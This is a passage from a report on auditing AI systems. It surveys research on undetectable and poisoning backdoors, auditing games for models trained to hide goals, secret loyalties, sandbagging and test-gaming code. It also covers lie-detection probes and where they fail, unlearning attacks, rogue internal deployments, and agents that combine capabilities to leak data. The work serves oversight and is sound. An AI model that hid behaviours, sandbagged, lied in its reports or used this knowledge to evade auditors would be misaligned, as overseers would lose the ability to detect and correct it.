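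A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. The figures for traditional tests show only that it could behave differently, but that possibility makes clean trials weaker evidence of safe use. Replaying real conversations seems a good remedy, because the model labelled them much as it labelled live traffic. Agents are harder to test this way because they also need convincing replies from their tools, which OpenAI used another language model to simulate. At first, a detector could easily tell simulated runs from real ones. Once the simulator had extra information, such as the original run and the code the agent had worked on, the simulated runs passed as real 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

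Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations. OpenAI tested 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, as a substitute. The resulting estimates of how often models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. This loss of accuracy is modest for an auditor who wants to know whether a failure is common or rare.

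### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

The total variation distance sets a limit for an auditor with unlimited computing time. Real auditors face a further limit, because finding a difference may take more computing time than anyone has. Cryptography relies on the same kind of limit. An encrypted message usually contains enough information to identify the original, but no known method can recover it in a reasonable time without the key.

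Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a dishonest developer can hide behaviour in the same way. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

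Their theorem has one part for auditors who see only outputs and another for auditors who also see the weights.

- **Outputs only.** Assume that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Then for every procedure for training a classifier, a developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect from outputs. Without the key, the auditor can't find even one input on which the tampered classifier and the original differ.
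- **Weights as well.** Assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Then a developer can plant an undetectable backdoor in classifiers trained with random Fourier features, even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and leaves untrained.

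They prove a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Cryptographers generally accept the assumptions behind both results, and much of modern encryption would fail if those assumptions were false.

This theorem concerns backdoors that a skilled and dishonest developer plants deliberately, so it doesn't imply that accidental faults are hard to find. The part about outputs applies very widely, but the backdoor it describes isn't designed to be hidden from someone who reads the weights. The part about weights covers networks far simpler than a modern language model. Still, the theorem rules out the general claim that an auditor with complete white-box access could always find a backdoor.

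Checking the training code and data would not be enough either. In the networks with random features, the developer has to tamper only with the random numbers. An auditor who confirmed that the developer had run the right program on the right data could still miss the backdoor, unless they also verified where the random numbers came from.

Later work has extended the theorem in some ways and limited it in others. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets the developer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. When the first layer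 compresses strongly, the total variation distance between tampered and honest networks is close to 0 even with all the weights visible, so unlimited computing time would not help an auditor tell them apart. Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition, because developers train the first layer along with the rest.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoning, a common method of planting backdoors, can't achieve this kind of secrecy. In a poisoning attack, the developer or an intruder adds examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the desired response. The training procedure must learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant. In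 tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found that the defender could recover the rule in every setting where the backdoor worked.

The argument covers only backdoors that enter through the labels of the training examples, not those that a developer writes into the weights or hides in the random numbers. The defender also needs the weights and a supply of labelled inputs, some of which trigger the backdoor, so the result is more useful after an incident than before one. If several suspicious bids had already come to light, an auditor of the purchasing agent might reconstruct the rule behind them, but an auditor who had never seen a triggered bid would lack the inputs the method requires.

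Removing a backdoor does not always require finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The paper's simplest methods give the suspect model a series of related random inputs and combine the answers, so that a few corrupted answers have little effect. These methods need no access to the weights, but they work only if the correct answers follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a linear or polynomial formula. They might suit the purchasing agent if the right score for a bid were close to a weighted sum of price, quality and delivery time, but they would offer no guarantee for the emails the agent writes to suppliers.

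## What experiments show about the value of deeper access

In principle, the best test that uses a model's internals is at least as good as the best test that uses only its outputs. To learn how much better it is, and whether real auditors find it, researchers build models with known faults and compare how well auditors do with different kinds of access.

### Access, data and computing power varied together

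Goyal and colleagues varied access, data, and computing power at once on three audit tasks. As the auditor, they used a probe trained on examples with known answers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the scores or probabilities behind the output, and then the model's hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe.

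In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for this, with five inputs each and a wide range of gaps. With reasonably large probes, more queries (up to 100 instead of 4) cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs, and the main problem is having too few of them. A larger probe also cut the error, by 0.02 to 0.10, because the probe had to learn to turn a set of answers into an estimate. For the purchasing agent's regional bias, an auditor would do better to ask for more queries than for the weights.

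The results for substituted answers were almost the reverse. In these tests, the developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input, chosen because the classifier gave it the opposite answer with similar confidence. AUROC measures how well a detector separates two classes, with 0.5 no better than guessing and 1.0 perfect. Probes that saw only yes-or-no predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Either answer looks plausible to an auditor who doesn't already know how the classifier behaves.

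Giving the probe the raw score behind each prediction raised the average AUROC by 0.08. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it may keep traces of the input the developer actually used, which later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only if the probe had access to more than the prediction.

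Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt instructed each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. Without access to hidden layers, probes with 3,000 transcripts reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With access to the hidden layer nearest the output, they reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The hidden layers may carry traces of the instruction to lie, even when a false reply looks just like a true one.

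Results differed considerably across the four models. From the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. On Mistral, unlike on the others, deeper layers kept helping and extra transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A rule about access that suits one model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra transcripts often made these results slightly worse. The probes had probably learned, in part, to recognise an instruction to lie, and more examples of instructed lies would make them rely more on that signal.

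These experiments are better evidence for the general pattern than for exactly how much of one resource can substitute for another. The classifiers were tiny and synthetic, the training lies were all told on instruction, and a different family of probes might do better with the same resources. The charts that compare resources also plot the best of 64 runs, chosen by test score. A real auditor couldn't choose a probe that way, and would often lack labelled examples to train one on.

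### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams of auditors look for it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score in training instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only black-box access through a programming interface (API).

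The game is weak evidence that auditors need the weights, because only one of the four teams went without them. If access had made no difference and one team had failed through bad luck, there would have been a one-in-four chance that it was this team. That team also lacked the training data, and searching the data might have exposed the objective without any analysis of the weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, the organisers would have needed at least one team, and preferably several, with the training data but not the weights.

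Games like this are also hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards.

### Automated auditors and planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. For example, some versions flattered users, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods of planting each behaviour and two methods of training the model not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

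With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools were all black-box:

- having the model continue a piece of raw text, outside the chat format (58.0 per cent)
- having the model write the user's next message (53.2 per cent)
- supplying the opening words of the model's reply (51.6 per cent)

In each case, another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

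Tools that read or altered the model's activations had mixed results. They worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. No tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training.

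In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had already found that black-box tools worked better in a simpler test. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In two of three settings, supplying the start of the reply ("My secret is:") let an auditing model guess the secret more than 90 per cent of the time. Tools that read the activations also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and its activations may then not contain it.

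Writing part of a model's reply, or having the model write the user's turn, can reveal a secret the model was trained to keep. This may work because such training seems to affect mainly what the model says as an assistant. Both techniques require more access than an ordinary chat account gives, but a company can allow them without revealing any internals, so auditors should probably ask for them early.

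Black-box tools can also fail completely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to secretly serve one party's interests, but only under certain conditions. When auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty, even if the auditors knew which conditions triggered it. Automated conversations didn't reliably distinguish the disloyal models from normal ones either. These results show that black-box tools' success in finding flattery or a secret word is weak evidence that they can find narrower faults, though an auditor with access to the weights might also have failed.

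All these results come from planted behaviours, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In an early version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models on only a narrow set of examples, which biased the activations towards the secret and made the white-box tools look unrealistically good on one family of models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary with how researchers plant a behaviour, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to natural behaviours.

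### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

A tool can produce the right evidence without leading the auditor to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could supply the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

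Other tools distracted the agent. One altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to misconduct they had not committed. The agent investigated these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Another tool gave the agent summaries of 50 earlier test conversations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours that ordinary chat normally reveals.

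The agent could also fail to interpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts picked out the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong hint. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating.

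Human auditors have similar trouble. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models and another judged them. Two of the models were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes. They judged only one of the five models correctly, and the only model they recommended as fit for release was sandbagging.

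The auditors would have made somewhat better predictions if they had used the probes better. They did not rely on them much, because the odd habits also triggered the probes and it was hard to check which signals were real. Access to activations is less useful to auditors who can't tell when to trust the results.

### Lie detectors with and without internals

An auditor of the purchasing agent would like to know when the agent reports checks it didn't make. A lie detector might help if it worked on lies its developers had not seen.

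*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four detectors with different access. Two were probes that read activations, one used token probabilities, and one was a language model that read the audited model's reasoning text. When a prompt told the audited models to lie, the detectors that used activations or probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it, the same detectors fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

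The detector that read the reasoning text still scored 0.82 on those models. However, Cooney and colleagues had looked for each model's hidden belief in its reasoning to check that the model held it. The models they tested were therefore ones that revealed their hidden beliefs in their reasoning, which favoured this detector.

More recent work suggests that the probes performed poorly partly because of how researchers trained them. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected about 163,000 transcripts from 28 sources, covering many kinds of falsehood, and trained larger probes on them. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, which was true for one model and a lie for the other. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, so a detector that read only the text could do no better than guess. The best probe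 separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

The variety of training data probably matters more than the quantity, which would explain why this result seems to conflict with Goyal and colleagues' finding that more data can make probes worse on unfamiliar lies. Their extra data consisted of more instructed lies, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues added examples from all 28 sources. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions often flag fiction and role-play, perhaps because they have learned to tell creative from factual writing.

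A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified statements by agents with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the runs with falsification, and at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. If a detector with rates similar to those at the first threshold screened 10,000 of the purchasing agent's reports, 100 of them false, it would catch about 57 of the false reports and wrongly flag about 198 true ones. That would be useful for deciding which reports a person should check, but not for certifying that the rest were honest.

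*AgentDecept* ran records of agents built on Google's Gemini through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied its probe to that model's activations, so it didn't need access to the agents' internals. An outside auditor could do the same with any agent whose records were available. This method could not tell the two identical denials apart, because the open model would receive the same text in both cases.

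### Fine-tuning as a test of hidden ability

The case for deeper access is stronger when an auditor wants to know what a model could do rather than what it usually does. For example, developers may try to make a model safe by removing dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. An auditor then has to check whether the knowledge is gone or just no longer appears in the model's outputs.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They attacked each version with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or activations. The original model answered 70 per cent of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. One of the best unlearning methods reduced this to 26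 per cent, and the most successful prompt raised it only to 28 per cent. Altering the model brought the score back to 66 per cent, so an auditor limited to prompts might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 versions. On 60 of them, it matched or beat a separate attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the researchers. Fine-tuning also took less compute than the leading prompt searches.

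Fine-tuning on biology texts can't have taught the models all the answers, because for six of the eight unlearning methods a single update to the weights, based on 64 examples, raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The models must already have had most of the knowledge. All of them came from one small original, so larger models may behave differently. If customers can only send prompts, fine-tuning may overstate what they could get out of the model. An auditor can still use the result as a cautious estimate of risk, but should report it as such.

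Fine-tuning is less reliable for catching a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. In the second phase of the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues let the auditors train the models. Training on one correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

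The auditors still judged only two of the five models correctly. They had the access they needed, but their combined 80 hours of work ran out before they could train one of the models or try the method on some tasks. Later analysis suggested that the missing tests would probably have corrected two of their three mistakes.

### When one resource can replace another

Queries and computing power can replace deeper access when a fault shows in ordinary outputs and the auditor can search the inputs systematically. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to audit small neural networks that predicted deaths after a type of brain haemorrhage. When it could run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did as well by querying a network as by seeing its weights.

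Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, then repeated the test with models trained on data from real stroke patients. Using queries alone, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Giving it the weights of two of the models hardly improved its descriptions of what those models computed. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of those that a program could check, 60 per cent failed, mostly because the effects were real but small, so such an auditor needs a second step to confirm its findings.

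These models had only 20 or 25 inputs, so an auditor could change one at a time and map the effect. A language model accepts far more possible prompts than anyone could try, so queries can't replace access to the weights in a search for an unknown trigger phrase. They could still replace it in an audit of how the purchasing agent treats price, quality and region, because the auditor can vary those one by one.

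Deeper access can sometimes save an auditor data or computing power. In the lie detection task, access to one hidden layer improved the probes slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did, and Che and colleagues restored hidden knowledge with less computing power than the prompt searches used. Access helps most in this way when data are scarce. A company that has only a few confirmed cases of lying can't supply 3,000 labelled transcripts, but it could give an auditor one layer of activations.

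When a model's outputs are the same with and without a fault, more data or computing can't make up for a lack of access. A larger probe didn't help the auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions, and an auditor can't tell which of two identical denials is a lie by rereading them. The auditor has to see something that differs, such as the activations, or training data that reveal which goal the model learned.

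Access can also be of limited use without computing power. When GPT-6 Astra had to read the clinical networks' weights without running any calculations, it was reliable with 353 weights but not with 3,457. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had it read the weights of small language models in the same way. It picked out a model poisoned during training in all 10 runs, and one poisoned by later training in 7 out of 10, but it never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. With similar results, an auditor of the purchasing agent would know that something was wrong with the model but could not tell the company which phrase to look for in its bids.

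## Choosing what to audit: model, system, agent or company

An auditor has to decide what to examine and how deeply. *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (Floridi, 2008) gives a precise way to describe the first decision. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of what it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite set of one or more observables.

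Colour, which can be red, amber or green, may be the only observable needed to describe a traffic light in Rome. This description leaves out brightness and how long each colour lasts, so nobody could use it to discover that the amber phase is too short. It also wouldn't work for Oxford, where red and amber light up together for part of the cycle.

The choice of observables therefore determines which questions an analysis can answer, and so what an audit can find. An auditor who collects only the purchasing agent's written reports may find that some of them contradict one another. The auditor can't find that the agent skipped an insurance check, because the auditor has no record of what the agent did.

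Some faults show up only when an auditor observes several things together. For example, the four traffic lights at a crossroads should never all be green at once. An inspector who tests each light separately will see it turn green, as it should, but can't learn whether the others were green at the same moment.

Floridi also describes an observer who sees a game of chess only along the columns that run from player to player. To this observer, a rook that moves up its column seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. An observer who sees only the rows has similar trouble. The two can reconstruct the game by matching their records move by move. Two narrow audits can fill each other's gaps in the same way, but only if they cover the same version of a product over the same period.

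*A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) applies Floridi's method to claims that an AI system's symbols have meaning, such as the claim that its word "cat" is about cats. The auditor must declare the standard, the test cases and the measurements, and must keep these choices separate from facts about the system. The same system can get a different result under a different standard. For example, it may pass an audit of whether its words refer to the right objects but fail an audit of whether it draws the right inferences.

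Researchers tested a small agent that moves around a map 10 units wide, following two-word commands such as "red west". Its interpretation of the six single words was never off by more than about 0.1 units. It carried out seven of the eight possible commands, including all six that had appeared in its training but only one of the two new ones. An auditor could truthfully report near-perfect accuracy on words, 87.5 per cent success on commands or 50 per cent success on new commands. Two new commands are too few to support a general conclusion, but only someone who looked at them separately would know to investigate how well the agent handles new commands.

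### Model, system and governance audits

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides audits of AI developers into three levels: model, system and governance. The paper is about auditors who work for a company and report to its board, but the division suits outside auditors too.

A model-level audit examines what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack and whether it still refuses harmful requests when users try to get around its refusals. It deals directly with a source of risk, so fixing the model can benefit every product built on it. However, it can't show whether the company protects the weights from theft. It is also the most expensive kind of audit, and its results go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new methods and developers keep changing their models.

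Model tests also reveal little about harms that depend on how people use the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recalls a model that helped decide which American patients received extra care. It used the cost of a patient's healthcare to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. An auditor who checked only how accurately it predicted costs could have missed the problem.

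A system-level audit examines whether the controls around a model work in live use. These include access rules, logging, monitoring, incident response and protection of the weights. Auditors can use established IT security methods, and their findings stay valid longer than findings about a model because infrastructure changes more slowly. They can learn whether the company would notice and contain a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), but not, from the controls alone, how often jailbreaks succeed or whether the model was safe enough to release.

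A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions about safety, what information they have and who can stop a release. It is the cheapest level to audit because auditors rely mainly on interviews, documents and walkthroughs. Its findings also stay current longest, since these arrangements rarely change. But a company with good procedures can still have bad practices. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and its policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. Gomez and colleagues use the case to argue that governance audits need supporting technical evidence.

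An earlier scheme, in *Auditing large language models* (2023), also has governance and model audits, but its third layer is the application audit, which examines a product built on a model. Application auditors ask whether the product's purpose is lawful and suits the model's known limits, and how the product affects different groups of people. The paper assigns most questions of discrimination to this layer, because what counts as unjust discrimination varies with the context and the country.

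Governance auditors need the most access, including to facilities, documents and staff, while application auditors can often work from inputs and outputs. According to *Auditing large language models*, the three kinds of audit give effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. The application auditor uses the model auditor's list of weaknesses to decide what to check, and the developer uses the application auditor's logs to decide what to fix. The governance auditor then checks that the developer has a process for acting on those logs.

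Neither scheme gives agents a level of their own. An agent's faults can depend on both its model and its tools, and some show only in the trace of a particular run, so it makes sense to treat the agent as a separate unit. Applied to the five faults of the purchasing agent and its maker, the choice of unit largely decides what an auditor could find:

| Fault | Model on sale | Live product | Traces of the agent's runs | Company's records and staff |
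|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional bias | Yes, with paired bids | Yes, with paired bids | Possibly, over many runs | Only if someone has tested for it |
| Trigger phrase | Possibly, but hard to find | Only if a test bid contains it | Only if a past bid contained it | Possibly, in the training data |
| Filter switched off | No | Yes, with fraudulent test orders | Only if they include the filter's results | Possibly, if someone recorded the decision |
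| Checks never made | At most a general tendency | No, from the reports alone | Yes | Unlikely |
| Riskier internal model | No | No | No | Yes, if the records are complete |

### Four forms of abstraction error

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still leave readers with a false belief about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion reached by treating a partial or simplified unit of analysis as the whole. They describe four forms.

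**Auditing the best-behaved system.** A company usually has many models and products, and it may show auditors the safest one. Suppose the purchasing agent's maker repairs the agent, and an auditor then finds it well controlled, while engineers are still using the riskier internal model. The finding is true of the agent, but a customer who applies it to the whole company will be badly misled.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which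 a set of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. Tests of the public products alone could not have shown whether this was true.

An auditor may test one configuration and draw conclusions about another. The purchasing agent's safety filter runs only in the test copy, so an auditor who uses that copy may wrongly report that customers have a working filter. Even if the test copy matched the live product on the day of the audit, an engineer could change the live product the next morning, so the auditor needs a way to check that the tested version is still in use.

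Suppose the company also has an archive agent, which can read suppliers' sealed bids but can't send messages, and a support agent, which can email suppliers but can't open bids. Neither can leak a rival's price on its own. But if an engineer lets them share notes, the archive agent can pass on a bid price that the support agent then emails to a competing supplier. An auditor who had tested each agent separately would have found nothing wrong.

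Evidence about a component in one system may also not apply when the component is used in another. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots. Kroll and colleagues connect this with the fatal crashes that followed, after which the whole fleet was grounded for more than a year.

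A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring, yet leave its training systems or stored weights comparatively exposed. An auditor who tried to break into the purchasing agent through a customer account might find excellent security, even if every contractor could read a drive that held a copy of the weights. A thief who took that copy could run the model without the product's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken intellectual property related to AI research from at least two leading companies, and they suspect there are many more cases.

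### The case for auditing the whole company

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the company as the most important unit of analysis. Their three main premises are that risk arises from interactions, that safe parts do not always make a safe whole, and that auditors tend to examine what is easiest to read.

#### Risk arises from interactions

Brundage and colleagues see risk as coming from a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance acting together. Safety engineering has long taken a similar view. Kroll and colleagues explain that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components, including people, affect one another.

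The purchasing agent's missing filter is a simple example. The filter works, but after customers complained about delays, an engineer with the authority to switch it off did so, and nobody made sure it was switched back on. An auditor who knew only that the setting was wrong could have it corrected, but the same thing might happen after the next round of complaints.

However, auditors still need to test components to learn how they interact. To judge whether the company would stop a fraudulent order, an auditor has to know how often the model approves one, how many the filter catches and what the manager notices. Kroll and colleagues accept that component tests are necessary, and deny only that these tests are enough to establish safety. The premise is therefore a good reason to gather evidence about the company as well as its models, but not to spend much less on testing the models.

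#### Safe parts do not always make a safe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this in a simple mathematical model. Each agent has a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities together produce another. For the archive and support agents, let *a* be reading sealed bids, *b* emailing suppliers and *f* leaking a rival's price. The rule is:

{*a*, *b*} → *f*

Working alone, the archive agent can reach only {*a*} and the support agent only {*b*}. Together they can reach {*a*, *b*, *f*}, which includes the forbidden outcome *f*. Two agents that each pass a safety check can therefore fail as a pair, however carefully their developers designed them.

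Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of problem for decades. The paper examines 900 records from public benchmarks of AI systems using several tools, and finds that 42.6 per cent contain a step that needs more than one capability at once. This shows that such dependencies are common, but it doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

An auditor can check the combined agents directly, so the proof does not imply that the audit must cover the whole company. The auditor lists the capabilities that the agents start with, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the results to the list and repeats until nothing new appears. In Spera's model, gaining one capability never removes another, so if all the agents together can't reach a forbidden outcome, no smaller group can either. With 20 agents, one calculation would replace separate checks on more than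 a million possible groups.

The calculation covers only the agents and rules on the auditor's list. If the auditor doesn't know that the archive and support agents can share notes, the result may be falsely reassuring. Somebody has to look across the company to find out which systems exist and how they connect, though they don't have to audit every department in equal detail.

#### Auditors examine what is easiest to read

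Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, choose what is easiest to assess over what matters most for risk. Their survey of practice up to December 2025 gives this some support, since outside assessors concentrated on technical systems, often just models, and comparatively rarely examined safety culture or the controls on a company's platform. Limited access probably explains part of this pattern, because most of these assessors had no more access than an ordinary user.

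Auditing a wider unit may not solve the problem, because a company's policies, organisation charts and minutes are also easy to read. An auditor who must cover an entire company on a fixed budget has good reason to rely on these documents, since governance audits are the cheapest kind. The auditor might then avoid judging the company by one benchmark but repeat the mistake that the Equifax case illustrates. At worst, the audit would give up precise findings about one system and produce vague findings about all the company's systems.

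#### Cost and the law

Company-wide audits are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that auditing one system for a few weeks or months could cost $300,000 to $600,000. A longer audit that also covers company practices might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight could cost several million dollars a year. Gomez and colleagues also rate an audit that combines all three levels as costly, but expect its results to last because auditors can detect a failure at one level through evidence from another.

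The law may leave the auditor little choice about what to audit. When *Auditing large language models* appeared, the EU's draft AI Act attached duties such as registration to high-risk AI systems. A company that must show that a particular system complies needs findings about that system, not just about the company's general management.

Other rules apply to the company as a whole. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. An auditor may therefore need to produce separate findings about a system and the company that runs it.

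The argument for auditing the company as the main unit is most convincing as a rule about conclusions, because nobody should declare a company safe just because one of its products behaved well. It is less convincing as a guide to where auditors should spend most of their time. Brundage and colleagues allow for this distinction, since they accept audits of single components as long as auditors relate their conclusions to the company and other audits cover the rest.

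### How a wide audit can miss a fault

An audit that covers many products can miss a fault because it runs too few tests on each. Suppose that the purchasing agent's maker sells 20 products that rank suppliers, and that an auditor can run 1,080 pairs of test bids. If the auditor uses all of them on the purchasing agent, that is enough to reliably detect its 55 per cent preference for the favoured region. If the auditor divides them evenly among the products, each gets 54 pairs, and a verdict on the purchasing agent would be wrong more than a third of the time.

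Pooling the results would be worse. If the other 19 products were fair, the favoured region would win about 50.25 per cent of the pairs, too close to chance to detect with a sample of that size. The auditor might honestly report no sign of regional bias across the company while suppliers who dealt with the purchasing agent continued to lose orders.

A company has the widest view of its own activities, but it can still overlook particular events. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI classed two incidents involving its agents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Some of the delay may have been in disclosure, but any delay in discovery would show that full access did not ensure that someone looked at the right runs in time.

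An auditor can reduce both risks by starting with a broad search and then narrowing it. A complete inventory of the maker's models would reveal the riskier internal one, and a map of its agents would show which of them could share information. The auditor could then spend most of the testing budget on the systems that seem most dangerous. To find the regional bias and the missing insurance checks, the auditor would still need paired bids and the traces of individual runs.

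## Whether the audited version is the one in use

An auditor can get accurate results from a test copy that no customer uses, as the purchasing agent's missing filter shows. The test copy and the version in use can differ by design or by accident, even when their weights are the same.

### How the same weights come to behave differently

A live product may differ from a test version in its system prompt, filters, routing and numerical precision, and also in what it adds to each request: passages from documents (retrieval), notes from earlier conversations (memory) or details about the user (personalisation). If the purchasing agent has a stored note that one customer complained about late deliveries, it may rank the same bids differently for that customer than for another.

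Auditors usually test models through an API, which leaves out many of these additions. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the APIs and the chat websites, within seconds of each other and with memory and personalisation turned off. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

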